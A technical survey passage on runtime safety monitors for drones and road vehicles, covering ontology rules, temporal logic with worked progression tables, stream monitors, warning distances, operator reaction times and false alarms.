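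The method has two weaknesses for a safety monitor. It chooses the source that needs the least processor time without considering accuracy, which de Leng and Heintz leave to future work. It also depends on precise descriptions. If the ontology contains only the term "altitude", DyKnow could replace a sensor that measures height above the ground with one that measures height above sea level. The monitor would then immediately report a false violation in Munich, which is about 500 metres above sea level, and could miss a real one in a polder below sea level.

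### Trusting the facts

In the system of Sieber and colleagues, the ontology and rules are on board the drone, and the drone itself writes the facts into the ontology. The monitor can therefore catch planning errors when the sensors are accurate, as when the drone flew into the pool zone on the test field, but it can't catch violations that faulty sensors hide. For example, if the altimeter reads 12 m too low, a drone that climbs until it shows 118 m is actually at 130 m, and the monitor reports nothing because it uses the same reading.

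An attacker can cause such an error by spoofing. Satellite positioning signals are weak, so a nearby transmitter can override them with false ones. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used counterfeit GPS signals to make a hovering drone descend, because the signals indicated that it was rising. A monitor that relied on the same signals would have recorded a climb that never happened. Neither Sieber and colleagues nor de Leng and Heintz tested their monitors with false data.

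The obvious defence is to add a source that doesn't share the fault, such as an air-pressure sensor on the drone, or radar or a camera on the ground. With two sources, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't determine which is correct, so the verdict should be "not yet known" and the report should include both values. With three, it can use the majority value if the sources don't all depend on the same signal. A position that the drone broadcasts by radio isn't independent if it comes from the drone's own satellite receiver.

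DyKnow could find a second source by its meaning, but wouldn't normally use it. When Puff joined Piff on the pitch, the system could have combined the ball positions from both robots, but it kept using Piff's alone because starting Puff's image processing would have taken more processor time. The user had to request the combined position explicitly. A program that minimises resource use will leave out a second sensor unless independent evidence is part of the requirement.

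The rules also need protection, because changing `120.0` to `1200.0` in a file would disable the altitude rule without causing an error message. A digital signature can prevent this. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key and rejects the file if even one character has changed. Sieber and colleagues suggest that authorities might certify a set of rules, and a signature would let the drone confirm that it is running the certified version.

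The signature has to cover the ontology as well as the rules. If somebody deletes the statement that every C3 drone is a `UAV`, the pool rule no longer applies to a drone recorded only as a `C3UAV`, even though the rule is unchanged. The file also needs a version number or an expiry date, because an attacker could otherwise send old rules with their valid signature.

A signature shows where a file comes from, but the file can still be wrong. The publisher of the German zones, for example, doesn't guarantee their accuracy. Signing the drone's own readings helps even less against a faulty or spoofed sensor, because the drone would sign false altitudes as well as true ones. If the monitor ran on the ground, someone who took over the drone couldn't change the rules, but the monitor would still get its facts from the drone unless the ground station had its own sensors.

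## Violations that unfold over time

Repeatedly checking the current state is enough to enforce a height limit, but not a rule like "leave the zone within 5 seconds". Suppose a drone enters the zone and hovers in place. Apart from the time of day, the ontology contains the same facts three seconds after entry as it does eight seconds after. A SWRL rule draws the same conclusion from the same facts, so it reports an error at both moments or at neither, although only the later one is a violation.

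The rule "No lane change without a signal" has the same problem. A car in the left lane with its signal off is normal if it has been there for a minute, but not if it was in the right lane a moment ago.

Developers can work around this by storing past events as facts about the present. For example, a program could record when the drone enters the zone, and a SWRL rule could compare that time with the current time. But the program also has to delete the entry time when the drone leaves, and the lane rule needs another program to remember the previous lane and signal. Part of each requirement is then in code that the supervisor can't read. With temporal logic, the author can write the whole requirement as one formula, and one general program keeps the necessary records for all the formulas.

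### Operators and verdicts

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of moments with a handful of operators:

- *next* φ: φ holds at the next moment.
- *always* φ: φ holds now and at every later moment.
- *eventually* φ: φ holds now or at some later moment.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. The formula φ until[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds from t up to but not including t′. The other operators follow from this one. "Eventually[a,b] φ" means "true until[a,b] φ", and "always[a,b] φ" means that "eventually[a,b] ¬φ" is false. The two rules can now be written as:

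```
always (inZone → eventually[0,5] ¬inZone)
always ((rightLane ∧ next leftLane) → signal)
```

The second formula covers only changes from right to left and requires a signal only at the last moment before the change. A law that requires drivers to signal in good time is easier to write with operators that refer to earlier moments, such as "since".

These formulas refer to the future, but a monitor has only the *trace*, the sequence of observations made so far. Baader, Bauer and Lippmann (2009), in *Runtime Verification Using a Temporal Description Logic*, therefore base the verdict on all possible continuations of the trace. The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. The 5-second rule can be violated, but a monitor can never report it as satisfied during the flight, because the drone could still enter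 the zone later and stay there. "The drone eventually lands" can be satisfied but never violated.

Some rules can get neither verdict. An example is a rule that a drone must keep returning to its base:

```
always (eventually atBase)
```

After any finite trace, a drone could still fulfil the rule "always (eventually atBase)" by returning to base and staying there, or break it by flying away for good. A monitor for this rule could therefore run for years without reaching a verdict. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because "always (eventually[0,3600] atBase)" is violated as soon as the drone has been away for more than an hour. *Runtime Verification Using a Temporal Description Logic Revisited* (Baader and Lippmann, 2014) recommends checking whether a monitor could ever reach a verdict before building it, and analyses how hard that check is.

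The meaning of a formula can also change when the trace is complete. On the recording of a finished flight, "always eventually atBase" only requires the drone to be at base at the last recorded moment. "Eventually always atBase" then means the same thing, which Westhofen and colleagues mention as one of the less obvious effects of finite traces.

### The 5-second rule, second by second

*Formula progression* checks such formulas as the observations arrive. At each step, a program takes the formula and the current observation and works out what must hold from the next observation on. The rule is violated if the result is "false" and satisfied if it is "true". Otherwise, the program waits for the next observation and uses the result as the new formula.

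For "always φ", the program progresses φ and keeps "always φ" for later. For "eventually[0,n] φ", it checks whether φ holds now. If so, the result is "true". If not, the result is "eventually[0,n−1] φ", or "false" if n is 0.

Let R be the 5-second rule, and suppose the drone's position arrives once a second:

| Second | Position | What must hold from the next second on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | outside | R |
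| 1 | inside | R and eventually[0,4] ¬inZone |
| 2 | inside | R and eventually[0,3] ¬inZone |
| 3 | inside | R and eventually[0,2] ¬inZone |
| 4 | inside | R and eventually[0,1] ¬inZone |
| 5 | inside | R and eventually[0,0] ¬inZone |
| 6 | inside | false |

The monitor reports the violation at second 6. By then the drone has been inside for five to six seconds, because it entered between seconds 0 and 1.

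At second 2, two deadlines apply. The one from second 1 has become "eventually[0,3]", and the new observation inside the zone adds "eventually[0,4]". The program keeps only the stricter deadline, because a drone that meets it also meets the other. Without this simplification, the formula would grow with every second the drone stayed inside. *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty* (de Leng and Heintz, 2019) shows the possible results for a rule of this form as a graph with only seven nodes: the original rule, the five versions with a deadline, and "false".

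If the drone had left at second 4, only R would have remained, and the drone could have returned at second 5 with another five seconds to leave. A drone that is outside for one observation in every six therefore complies. A stricter rule would require it to stay outside for longer, for example ten seconds with "eventually[0,5] always[0,10] ¬inZone".

### When one position is missing

Now suppose that the position for second 3 never arrives and that the drone is inside at every other second from 1 on. The program has to continue with both possibilities. In this table, the numbers are the seconds left in the current deadline, so 2 stands for "eventually[0,2] ¬inZone":

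| Second | Position | If inside at second 3 | If outside at second 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | inside | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | missing | 2 | no deadline |
| 4 | inside | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | inside | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | inside | violated | 2 |
| 7 | inside | violated | 1 |
| 8 | inside | violated | 0 |
| 9 | inside | violated | violated |

One missing position delays the definite verdict from second 6 to second 9. If the drone leaves for good at second 7, the monitor never reaches a definite verdict on whether the drone broke the rule.

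A simpler method keeps a single formula and adds a third truth value, U, for "unknown". "U or true" is true and "U and false" is false, because the unknown part can't change the result, while "U or false" and "U and true" remain unknown. *Stream Reasoning using Temporal Logic for Autonomous System* (Heintz, 2015) applies this to a rule that two regions must separate within two time units whenever they partly overlap. The uncertainty in its example comes from reasoning, not from a failed sensor. Region a touches region c from outside, and c lies within b, so a must either partly overlap b or lie inside it, but the program can't determine which. It continues with the formula "U or eventually[0,2] separate". Two steps later the regions have separated, so the formula becomes "U or true", which is true.

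This takes little computation, but it loses the connections between unknown facts. If the drone's position is unknown, "inside the zone" and "outside the zone" both have the value U. "Inside or outside" then also has the value U, although it must be true.

De Leng and Heintz instead keep all the possibilities and give each one a probability. If the drone is equally likely to have been inside or outside at second 3, the probability of a violation is 50 per cent at second 6 and 100 per cent at second 9. These probabilities are more useful to a supervisor than "not yet known". However, the method treats the states at different moments as independent. A drone that was inside at seconds 2 and 4 was most likely inside at second 3, so 50 per cent is probably far too low. De Leng and Heintz call their assumptions strict and hope to relax them.

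The number of possibilities can also become large when deadlines are long. To limit it, the program can delete the least likely formulas and record the total probability discarded. The true probability of a violation then lies between the computed value and that value plus the discarded amount.

De Leng and Heintz tested this on a rule that whenever p is false, a period of 10 time units in which p stays true must begin within the next 100. In the test data, p was true in 80 per cent of observations and unknown in the rest. Without limits, the program took 144 seconds to process about 227,000 observations. With the tightest limits they tried, it took 89 seconds and discarded at most 1 per cent of the probability. Both runs averaged less than a millisecond per observation.

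The test ended when 99 per cent of the probability had reached a verdict, and the program can only reach the verdict "violated" for a rule like this. The monitor therefore put the probability of a violation at about 99 per cent, although p was never observed to be false. This result is correct under the test's assumptions, because a small chance of a violation in each stretch of data adds up over time. But on a long flight with patchy data, a supervisor would need the probability of a violation in the last minute rather than since take-off.

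### DyKnow's formulas for drones

The original progression procedure for MTL comes from work on planning by Bacchus and Kabanza in the 1990s. The Linköping researchers used progression to monitor real drones, with DyKnow supplying the observations. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, describe a drone that delivers boxes of food and medicine after a disaster, picking them up with an electromagnet. When it tries to pick up a box, the monitor starts checking this formula, with times in milliseconds:

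```
eventually[0,5000] always[0,1000] attached(uav, box)
```

The magnet must grip the box within five seconds and then hold it for at least one more second. The second condition catches cases where the magnet grips the box only for an instant.

Another formula detects a box that falls off on the way. It uses *execution flags*, which are facts about what the drone is currently doing:

```
executing-attach until[0,5000]
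  (attached until executing-detach)
```

The planning software can generate such formulas itself. It finds that picking up the box makes "attached" true, that putting the box down requires "attached", and that no action in between changes it. The monitor should therefore check that "attached" stays true for the whole flight. This saves people from writing these rules, but it only covers what the plan depends on, so a supervisor would still have to write the rules about hospitals and swimming pools.

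Temporal operators can also prevent false alarms from noisy sensors. Under "always speed ≤ T", a single wrong reading counts as a violation. Kvarnström and colleagues consider "always eventually[0,τ] speed ≤ T", which tolerates brief peaks, but a drone could comply with it by slowing down for one reading every τ milliseconds. Their third version is

```
always (speed > T →
  eventually[0,τ] always[0,τ′] speed ≤ T)
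```

so a drone that exceeds the limit must soon return to a permitted speed and stay there for a time τ′. The price is a later report when the drone really is too fast.

Their formula for engine power uses the same idea. A drone may exceed its maximum continuous power M by a factor f for up to τ milliseconds, if it then stays at or below M for at least τ′:

```
always (power > M → (power < f·M)
  until[0,τ] always[0,τ′] power ≤ M)
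```

Heintz also gives two formulas about areas. One requires every drone to always stay clear of every restricted area. The other requires a drone that partly overlaps an urban area to be above 100 metres within two minutes. "Partly overlaps" is risky, because in this spatial logic a drone completely inside the urban area doesn't partly overlap it. If the drone is outside the area at one observation and completely inside at the next, the rule never applies to it.

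DyKnow can also recognise a manoeuvre using a *chronicle*, a pattern of events with limits on the time between them. Heintz's *Spatio-Temporal Stream Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* presents a chronicle for overtaking with three events: one car gets behind another, then beside it, and then in front of it, all within 30 seconds. A chronicle finds each occurrence of a pattern, whereas a formula checks whether a requirement is met, so a monitor could use chronicles to supply facts for its formulas.

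Progression took little computing power even on the hardware of 2008. Kvarnström and colleagues measured it on the drone's 1.4 GHz processor, with an observation every 100 milliseconds and the data that made the formulas hardest to check. The processor could handle about 2,500 copies of "always eventually[0,1000] p", or 1,500 copies of a more complicated formula like the third speed rule. They found that any bottleneck was in obtaining and processing the sensor data.

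### Ontology statements inside the formulas

In DyKnow's formulas, "attached" is just a name whose value comes from a data stream. Baader and colleagues replace such names with statements in a description logic called ALC, which supports "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". They call the combination ALC-LTL. For example, a formula can contain the statement

drone1 : ∃isIn.HospitalZone

which means that drone 1 is in some hospital zone. It has no time limits, but if an observation arrives every second, "within 5 seconds" can be written with "next" operators: outside now, or at the next moment, or at the one after that, and so on.

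An observation is then a possibly incomplete set of facts. For example, it may contain the fact that drone 1 is in zone 7 but not the zone's type. For each statement in the formula, either the statement follows from the facts, its negation does, or neither does. As in the ontologies of Sieber and colleagues, a missing fact is unknown, not false.

The monitor is an automaton, a set of states connected by transitions. Each state has one of the three verdicts, and each observation moves the monitor to a new state. Baader and colleagues build the monitor from two automata, one for the formula and one for its negation, and it keeps track of every state that each could have reached. The verdict is "violated" if the formula can't be fulfilled from any of the states its automaton could be in, "satisfied" if the same is true of the negation, and "not yet known" otherwise.

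If an observation is incomplete, the monitor follows the transitions for every combination of truth values that agrees with the facts. For example, if the formula contains two independent statements and the facts determine the truth of only one, two combinations remain. The monitor follows both, much as the table above tracks both possible positions at second 3.

Baader and colleagues suggest using such a monitor in an emergency ward. Measurements and medical records would supply facts about a patient's condition, expressed in terms from a medical ontology, and a formula would describe a critical situation. The verdict "satisfied" would trigger the alarm for this formula, whereas "violated" triggers it for a safety rule. A supervisor who receives both kinds of formula could easily confuse which verdict should trigger the alarm.

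#### Two reasons for "not yet known"

A verdict can be "not yet known" because it depends on what the vehicle does next, or because facts about what the vehicle has already done are missing. After three complete observations inside the zone, the verdict on the 5-second rule is not yet known only because the drone may still leave in time. At second 6 in the second table, it is not yet known because the drone's position at second 3 is unknown.

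If the outcome depends on the future, a supervisor can reasonably wait, or order the drone to land before the deadline passes. If a fact is missing, waiting may not help, and it would be better to check another source, such as a ground radar's record of second 3.

Baader and colleagues identify both causes, but their monitor returns the same verdict for both. A program could distinguish them by filling the gaps in every possible way and comparing the verdicts. At second 4, both ways of filling the gap give "not yet known", so the missing position makes no difference yet. At second 6, one gives "violated" and the other "not yet known", so the missing position is one of the causes. De Leng and Heintz's graph already contains this information, because it shows a positive probability of "violated".

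Class knowledge can also reduce the number of open verdicts. If zone 7 is recorded as an eye clinic, and every eye clinic is a hospital zone, the statement about drone 1 follows. Baader and Lippmann add such background knowledge to the monitor in their 2014 version, along with operators that refer to the past. They also introduce a fourth verdict for observations that contradict the background knowledge, which happens when the ontology is wrong or a sensor is faulty.

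#### The cost of fixed meanings

Some classes and relations stay the same over time. A patient's father doesn't change, and a C3 drone normally remains a C3 drone throughout a flight, but its position changes constantly. Baader and colleagues allow a class or relation to be declared *rigid*, meaning it has the same members at every moment. If the class of C3 drones is rigid and one observation shows that drone 1 belongs to it, the monitor can use this fact for all other observations.

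Rigid names make the reasoning harder because the monitor can no longer treat each moment separately. It has to check that the assumptions it uses to fill gaps in different observations are consistent with each other, so it must store the combinations of truth values it has already used.

In the worst case, deciding whether an ALC-LTL formula can be satisfied takes exponential time without rigid names and doubly exponential time with them. The size of the 2009 monitors can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula without rigid names and triply exponential with them. For n = 4, the single exponential 2ⁿ is 16, the double exponential is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and the triple exponential, 2 to the power of 65,536, has almost 20,000 digits.

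Baader and Lippmann improved this considerably by showing that a monitor of doubly exponential size is always enough, even with rigid names and incomplete observations. They also proved that this bound can't be improved in the worst case, because some formulas of ordinary LTL already require monitors of that size. Adding an ontology to the formulas therefore doesn't raise the worst-case bound.

These figures are less of a problem than they seem, because rules are usually short and Baader and colleagues found on several small examples that standard simplifications can make the automata much smaller. Once the monitor is built, the time it takes to process an observation doesn't depend on how long the vehicle has been running. However, each incomplete observation requires several consistency checks by a reasoner, and these can take exponential time in the size of the formula and the set of facts.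 Neither construction comes with timings on vehicle data.

### Searching recorded traffic

ALC-LTL formulas refer to particular things, such as drone 1, but in traffic nobody knows beforehand which vehicles will appear. Westhofen and colleagues therefore use *metric temporal conjunctive queries*, which combine temporal operators with database queries. A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by "and", with variables for the things to find. For example, ∃v. Vehicle(v) ∧ drives(d, v) finds every d that drives some vehicle. A temporal query returns every thing or pair of things that fits the whole pattern over time.

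One of their queries looks for vehicles x that pass a parked vehicle y on a two-lane road:

```
always (∃r. Vehicle(x) ∧ 2_Lane_Road(r)
        ∧ intersects(r, x) ∧ Parking_Vehicle(y))
∧ eventually (in_front_of(y, x) ∧
   ((in_proximity(x, y) ∧ to_the_side_of(y, x))
     until behind(y, x)))
```

The first part requires x to be on a two-lane road and y to be parked throughout. The second part describes the manoeuvre. At some moment y is ahead of x, and from then on y is close by and to the side until it is behind x.

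In the ontology, a vehicle that has a speed of 0.0 and stands on a parking spot is a parking vehicle, and a road with exactly two lanes is a two-lane road. The reasoner can therefore recognise both without labels in the data. Because "always" covers the whole recording, the query misses a car that passes y properly but turns into a one-lane street a few seconds later. It also misses the manoeuvre if y drives away before the recording ends.

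To answer a query, the program builds an automaton for the query's negation and runs it for each candidate. A candidate is an answer if the automaton never ends in an accepting state, however the missing facts are filled in. With 46 individuals, a query with two variables has 46² = 2,116 candidate pairs. To save time, the program first rules out candidates with ordinary queries on single moments. In one test scene, this removed 97.9 to 99.7 per cent of them, depending on the query.

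Westhofen and colleagues had real traffic data from an intersection in Germany, but the data were proprietary and they couldn't vary the amount of traffic. So they wrote a generator for artificial scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A typical scene at a T-junction lasts 20 seconds, with ten observations a second, and contains 46 individuals and about 648,000 recorded facts, or roughly 3,200 for each moment. The ontology defines 676 classes and 213 relations.

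The experiments covered four queries on scenes of different sizes at a T-junction and a crossroads, with a limit of ten hours per run. The fastest run, a search for vehicles whose paths cross those of pedestrians or cyclists, took 25.54 seconds. Only searches for lane changes without a signal reached the limit, on all but the smallest crossroads scene. In one of these, the first stage removed 99.83 per cent of the candidates in 2.38 minutes, but 960 remained. To finish in time, the program would have had to average at most 0.19 seconds per remaining candidate at each of the 200 moments. Each candidate needed several checks, and a single check took tens of milliseconds.

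Westhofen and colleagues built the method for recorded test drives, but one result is encouraging for runtime use. On the 46-individual scene, the fast first stage found all the correct answers to all four queries without the slow second stage. A monitor that used only the first stage would be much faster, but it could miss violations on other data.

### Faster answers by rewriting

Westhofen, Jung and Neider, in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*, replaced the automaton in 2025 with a method that resembles progression. It separates each query into conditions on the present moment and conditions on the rest of the recording. For "until", the rewriting step is

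φ until ψ  =  ψ ∨ (φ ∧ next(φ until ψ))

so either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the same formula must hold from the next moment on. The program answers the present part with the reasoner, moves on to the next moment, and combines the results.

The difficulty is with "or", because a reasoner may know that one of two things is true without knowing which. In an example adapted from the paper, a car is always in the left or the right lane. It is in the left lane at second 0 and in the right lane at second 2, but its position at second 1 is missing. If it was in the right lane at second 1, it changed lanes between seconds 0 and 1. If it was in the left lane, it changed between seconds 1 and 2. Either way, it moved directly from left to right between one second and the next, although we can't tell when. Heintz's three-valued logic would give "unknown" for whether this happened, because it evaluates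 each moment separately and finds both possible changes uncertain.

Checks that have to consider several alternatives together are slow, and the automaton method made many that it didn't need. The new method was faster on all 70 test cases. For the largest scene of each kind that the old method could finish, the times in seconds were:

| Query | T-junction, old | T-junction, new | Crossroads, old | Crossroads, new |
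|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path crosses a pedestrian's or cyclist's | 626 | 17 | 457 | 24 |
| Passing a parked vehicle | 2,938 | 133 | 351 | 1.5 |
| Turning right | 1,420 | 904 | 2,209 | 1,500 |
| Changing lanes without a signal | 13,409 | 4,971 | 31,733 | 7,207 |

On average, the new method was 19 times faster, but the speedup ranged from less than 2 times for right turns to more than 200 times for parked vehicles at the crossroads, where there were none. The new method also solved three cases in 3.5, 5.7 and 7.9 hours that the old method had not solved within the ten-hour limit.

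Two of the eight new times in the table are below the 20 seconds that the traffic lasted. The lane-change query still takes far longer than that. At the T-junction, it needs about 25 seconds of computing for each tenth of a second of traffic.

The 2025 paper includes a quick test that identifies some queries that never need the slow checks. These include "always φ", "eventually φ" and combinations of the two with "and", where φ is a conjunctive query. A rule's author could run the test while writing and rephrase any rule that fails. But the query about the car's two lanes fails the test, as does any formula with "not", including a direct translation of the 5-second rule.

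In a doctoral thesis on monitoring drones, Schirmer (2026) proposes *temporal behaviour trees*. These combine temporal languages with behaviour trees, a way of organising robots' tasks that a reviewer had suggested to Sieber and colleagues. The tree divides a complicated task into smaller parts, and developers can use it to add monitoring to existing applications.

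## Whether a warning comes in time

A correct verdict can still reach the supervisor too late. When the drone of Sieber and colleagues entered the pool zone on the test field, the monitor reported it, but the drone flew further into the zone while the supervisor decided to order a landing. The delay between a violation and the end of it has several parts:

1. *Sensing*: a sensor measures the drone's position.
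2. *Updating*: software turns the measurement into a fact and writes it into the knowledge base.
3. *Reasoning*: the reasoner applies the rules.
4. *Transmission*: the report travels to the supervisor, and later the command travels back.
5. *Human reaction*: the supervisor notices the report, understands it and chooses a command.
6. *Vehicle response*: the drone brakes, turns or descends.

A monitor that works in rounds can take up to twice as long to give a warning as its reasoner takes to complete a round. Suppose each round takes one second and a drone crosses a boundary just after a round has read its position. Nearly a second passes before the next round starts, and another second passes before that round ends.

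### The warning distance

Sieber and colleagues therefore suggest warning the supervisor before the drone enters a zone. The warning has to come while the drone is still far enough away to stop. Let v be its speed, t the supervisor's reaction time, a the deceleration and b a fixed buffer. The drone covers v·t during the reaction. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) while braking. The minimum warning distance is

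d = v·t + v²/(2a) + b

At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 3 m/s² and a buffer of 5 metres, the required distance is 45 + 37.5 + 5 = 87.5 metres. At half the speed, it is about 37 metres, because the reaction distance halves and the braking distance falls to a quarter.

The formula leaves out the time that messages and data processing take. One second of reasoning adds 15 metres, for a total of 102.5 metres. If the monitor works in one-second rounds and the drone crosses the warning line at the worst moment, the total is almost 117.5 metres.

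Sieber and colleagues offer this as a concept for discussion and haven't built it. It could produce needless warnings, because drones often fly close to a limit without breaking it. In their simulated mission, the drone observed traffic from 80 metres and climbed to 120 metres between locations. If it climbed at 5 m/s, the same formula without a buffer would trigger a warning at about 101 metres on every climb, even though the drone would level off at exactly the permitted height.

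Zones have a similar problem. If the monitor counted only a drone's speed towards the zone, it would avoid a false warning when the drone flies past a hospital 50 metres away. But if the drone then turned towards the hospital at 15 m/s, the warning would come too late. The drone's planned path would help to distinguish the two cases, as it does in REDriver, but Sieber and colleagues treat the mission software as a black box.

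### How long the reasoner takes

Sieber and colleagues report no processing times of their own, but cite a 2022 benchmark by Scioscia and colleagues that relates computing time to ontology size for several reasoners.

If the numbers of drones and zones both double, a rule about one drone and one zone has four times as many possible combinations, and a rule about two drones and one zone has eight times as many. Good reasoners skip most combinations, so the time needed to check the rule may grow much more slowly. Checking can still take too long for a warning to be useful, as it did for the temporal queries on recorded traffic.

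Sieber and colleagues suggest dropping unneeded modules, switching off rules or compiling the rules into a behaviour tree, but they haven't tested any of these remedies.

Switching off a rule is safe only if the reason it doesn't apply can't change during the flight. The simulated drone belonged to class C5, so it didn't need the altitude rule for C3 drones. The pool rule doesn't apply at 8:55 but will at 9:00, so switching it off at 8:55 would be unsafe. Removing a module can also disable rules elsewhere that rely on its class knowledge.

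A behaviour tree can save work by checking a shared condition once. For example, it could check whether the drone is in any zone, and go through the rules for hospitals, pools and prisons only if it is. But shared branches make the tree hard to maintain, and if the rules stay separate, the tree repeats the same checks.

### Monitors with known limits

A *stream monitor* avoids open-ended reasoning by calculating directly with incoming sensor values. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) describe one for an uncrewed helicopter of the German Aerospace Center in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*. They write the requirements in RTLola, a language in which *input streams* carry sensor readings, *output streams* carry values calculated from them, and *triggers* define when to raise an alarm. One trigger issues a warning if the satellite receiver reports fewer than nine satellites more than 12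 times in five seconds.

RTLola's developers can work out before the flight how much memory a monitor will need. For example, to compute the average altitude over the past two minutes, updated once a second, the monitor can keep a sum and a count for each of the last 120 seconds instead of storing every reading. These take the same amount of memory however often the altimeter reports.

Baumeister and colleagues translated their requirements into circuits on an FPGA, a chip whose logic developers can configure. The chip is separate from the flight computer, so the monitor can't take processor time or memory from the controls. Each of their three sets of requirements needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts. The monitor evaluates some triggers as soon as data arrive, and others at fixed intervals, reporting those results with the next input. At 100 inputs a second, the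 wait for the next input is at most 10 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 15 centimetres.

The tradeoff is that the monitor has no class knowledge. It can detect that the helicopter has crossed a line, but not that the line surrounds a hospital or that the operator has permission to cross it. This version of RTLola also can't create a new set of streams for each new object that appears during the flight, such as another aircraft.

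Zones also use up the chip's logic quickly. The geofence had twelve sides, each with its own circuit, and took up at least half of the logic (the published percentages and counts don't quite agree). A map with thousands of zones wouldn't fit. The corners were fixed in the specification, so adding a zone during a flight would mean rebuilding the circuits.

#### Running both

The two kinds of monitor could divide the work. A reasoner would use the ontology to determine which limits apply to the drone, given the date and its permissions. It would send these limits to the stream monitor as numbers, such as a maximum altitude of 120 metres and the coordinates of the corners of the nearest forbidden zones. The stream monitor would check every new position against them. If the reasoner took ten seconds, the limits would be updated late, but the stream monitor would still detect violations of the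 current limits without that delay.

This works best when the limits change slowly, as they do for permissions and most zones. If the reasoner crashed, the stream monitor would keep using old limits, so it would need a trigger that fires when the reasoner hasn't updated them recently. Developers would also have to check that both programs interpret each rule the same way.

### How quickly supervisors respond

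Human reaction time is probably the least certain number in the formula. Sieber and colleagues use 2 to 3 seconds, taken from research on air traffic controllers, because they found no comparable figure for drone operators. A NASA experiment suggests that this estimate may be much too low.

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 military drone pilots (the abstract gives 16) control one, three and five simulated Reaper drones in turn. Each run lasted 40 minutes and included six conflicts with other aircraft. The time from the alert to the first avoiding manoeuvre averaged 12 seconds with one drone and 15 with three or five. Pilots responded to urgent warnings in 10 seconds on average, and to less urgent ones in 18.

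Most of the difference between one drone and several came from simultaneous alerts. When two drones had a conflict at once, pilots usually dealt first with the one already selected on their display, and the other waited about 30 seconds. Some pilots didn't notice the second conflict until it became urgent and triggered another sound.

With the same speed, braking and buffer as before, these times give much longer warning distances:

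| Reaction time | Warning distance |
|---|---|
| 3 s, from air traffic controllers | 87.5 m |
| 10 s, urgent warning | 192.5 m |
| 18 s, less urgent warning | 312.5 m |
| 30 s, second of two simultaneous alerts | 492.5 m |

These figures don't apply directly to a supervisor. NASA's pilots had to choose a new heading or altitude and enter it, whereas a supervisor only has to choose between landing, returning and ignoring the report. The less urgent alerts also gave the pilots time to speak to air traffic control first. But the pilots were experienced and expected conflicts. The times are also all averages, so a warning distance based on them will be too short for many of the slower responses.

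Pilots kept the required separation in 262 of 265 conflicts, and only one of the three failures was due to a late response. They did much worse on tasks without an alert. They had to keep each drone circling over a target for four or five minutes and then move it on, and they overran by an average of 16 seconds with one drone, 76 with three and 214 with five. This strongly supports using alerts, since people supervising several vehicles can't be expected to notice a problem by watching the screen.

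The pilots thought three drones were about as many as they could comfortably manage. Later NASA research with simulated displays, reported by Aerospace America, found that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people watched up to four drones, and one of the experts had time to read the details for only one drone.

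Predictive warnings can sometimes allow enough time for slow responses. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) analyses seven missions in which drones observed animals. In four of them, animals fled an average of 51 seconds after the system detected that they had become unusually alert. But the shortest interval was 22 seconds, which would have been too short for a supervisor who took 30 seconds to respond.

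### False alarms

Warning earlier gives the supervisor more time but also produces more false alarms. If a circular zone has a radius of 100 metres, a warning margin of 87.5 metres makes the area that triggers a warning 3.5 times as large as the zone. A margin of 492.5 metres makes it 35 times as large, and many drones will enter it on flights that do not need to go near the zone.

Even an accurate predictor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one approach in a hundred would end in a violation, and the monitor warns during that one but also during ten of the other 99. Then only one warning in eleven is justified.

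Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied how people react to such errors. Of four groups of participants, one had no monitor for system failures, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60 per cent reliable. One of the unreliable monitors erred mostly by giving false alarms, and the other mostly by missing failures. The results fitted a model that distinguishes *compliance*, or acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, or attending to other things while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond worse to real failures. Misses reduce reliance, so people keep checking the instruments and do worse at their other tasks.

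A supervisor of several drones needs a monitor that gives few false alarms and misses few violations. If false alarms are frequent, the supervisor will react more slowly, which may cancel the benefit of the longer warning distance. If the monitor misses violations, the supervisor has to go back to watching every drone.

How many alerts people will accept depends on the stakes. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a monitor for military teams. Its developers preferred extra alerts to missed ones, and it issued 78 alerts in 13.5 hours at one level of command and 36 in 1.5 hours at another. Evaluators considered fewer than 10 per cent of them not worth issuing, and none of those were among the most urgent.

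A single cause can also trigger many alerts. Baumeister and colleagues pushed an aircraft around an enclosed yard by hand, where walls reflected the satellite signals. When they later replayed the data, the monitor reported 113 violations concerning the satellite receiver and another 36 disagreements between the receiver and the motion sensors. One report that the position was unreliable would be more useful to a supervisor. For drones that search for incidents, *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) similarly suggests combining neighbouring images into one report and ranking the reports by score, because even a successful mission can leave the operator with dozens of images to check. It hasn't tested this with people.

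### When the link fails

This assumes that the report reaches the supervisor and the command reaches the drone. If the link fails, the supervisor's reaction time has no upper limit, so no warning distance is long enough.

The ground station can detect the failure if the drone sends a short message every second, even when nothing is wrong. If the alarm sounds after three missing messages, a drone at 15 m/s will have flown about 45 metres before the supervisor finds out. The supervisor still can't command it, so someone has to decide before take-off what the drone will do by itself. An automatic stop with a delay of a tenth of a second needs 1.5 + 37.5 + 5 = 44 metres, much less than a human response needs.

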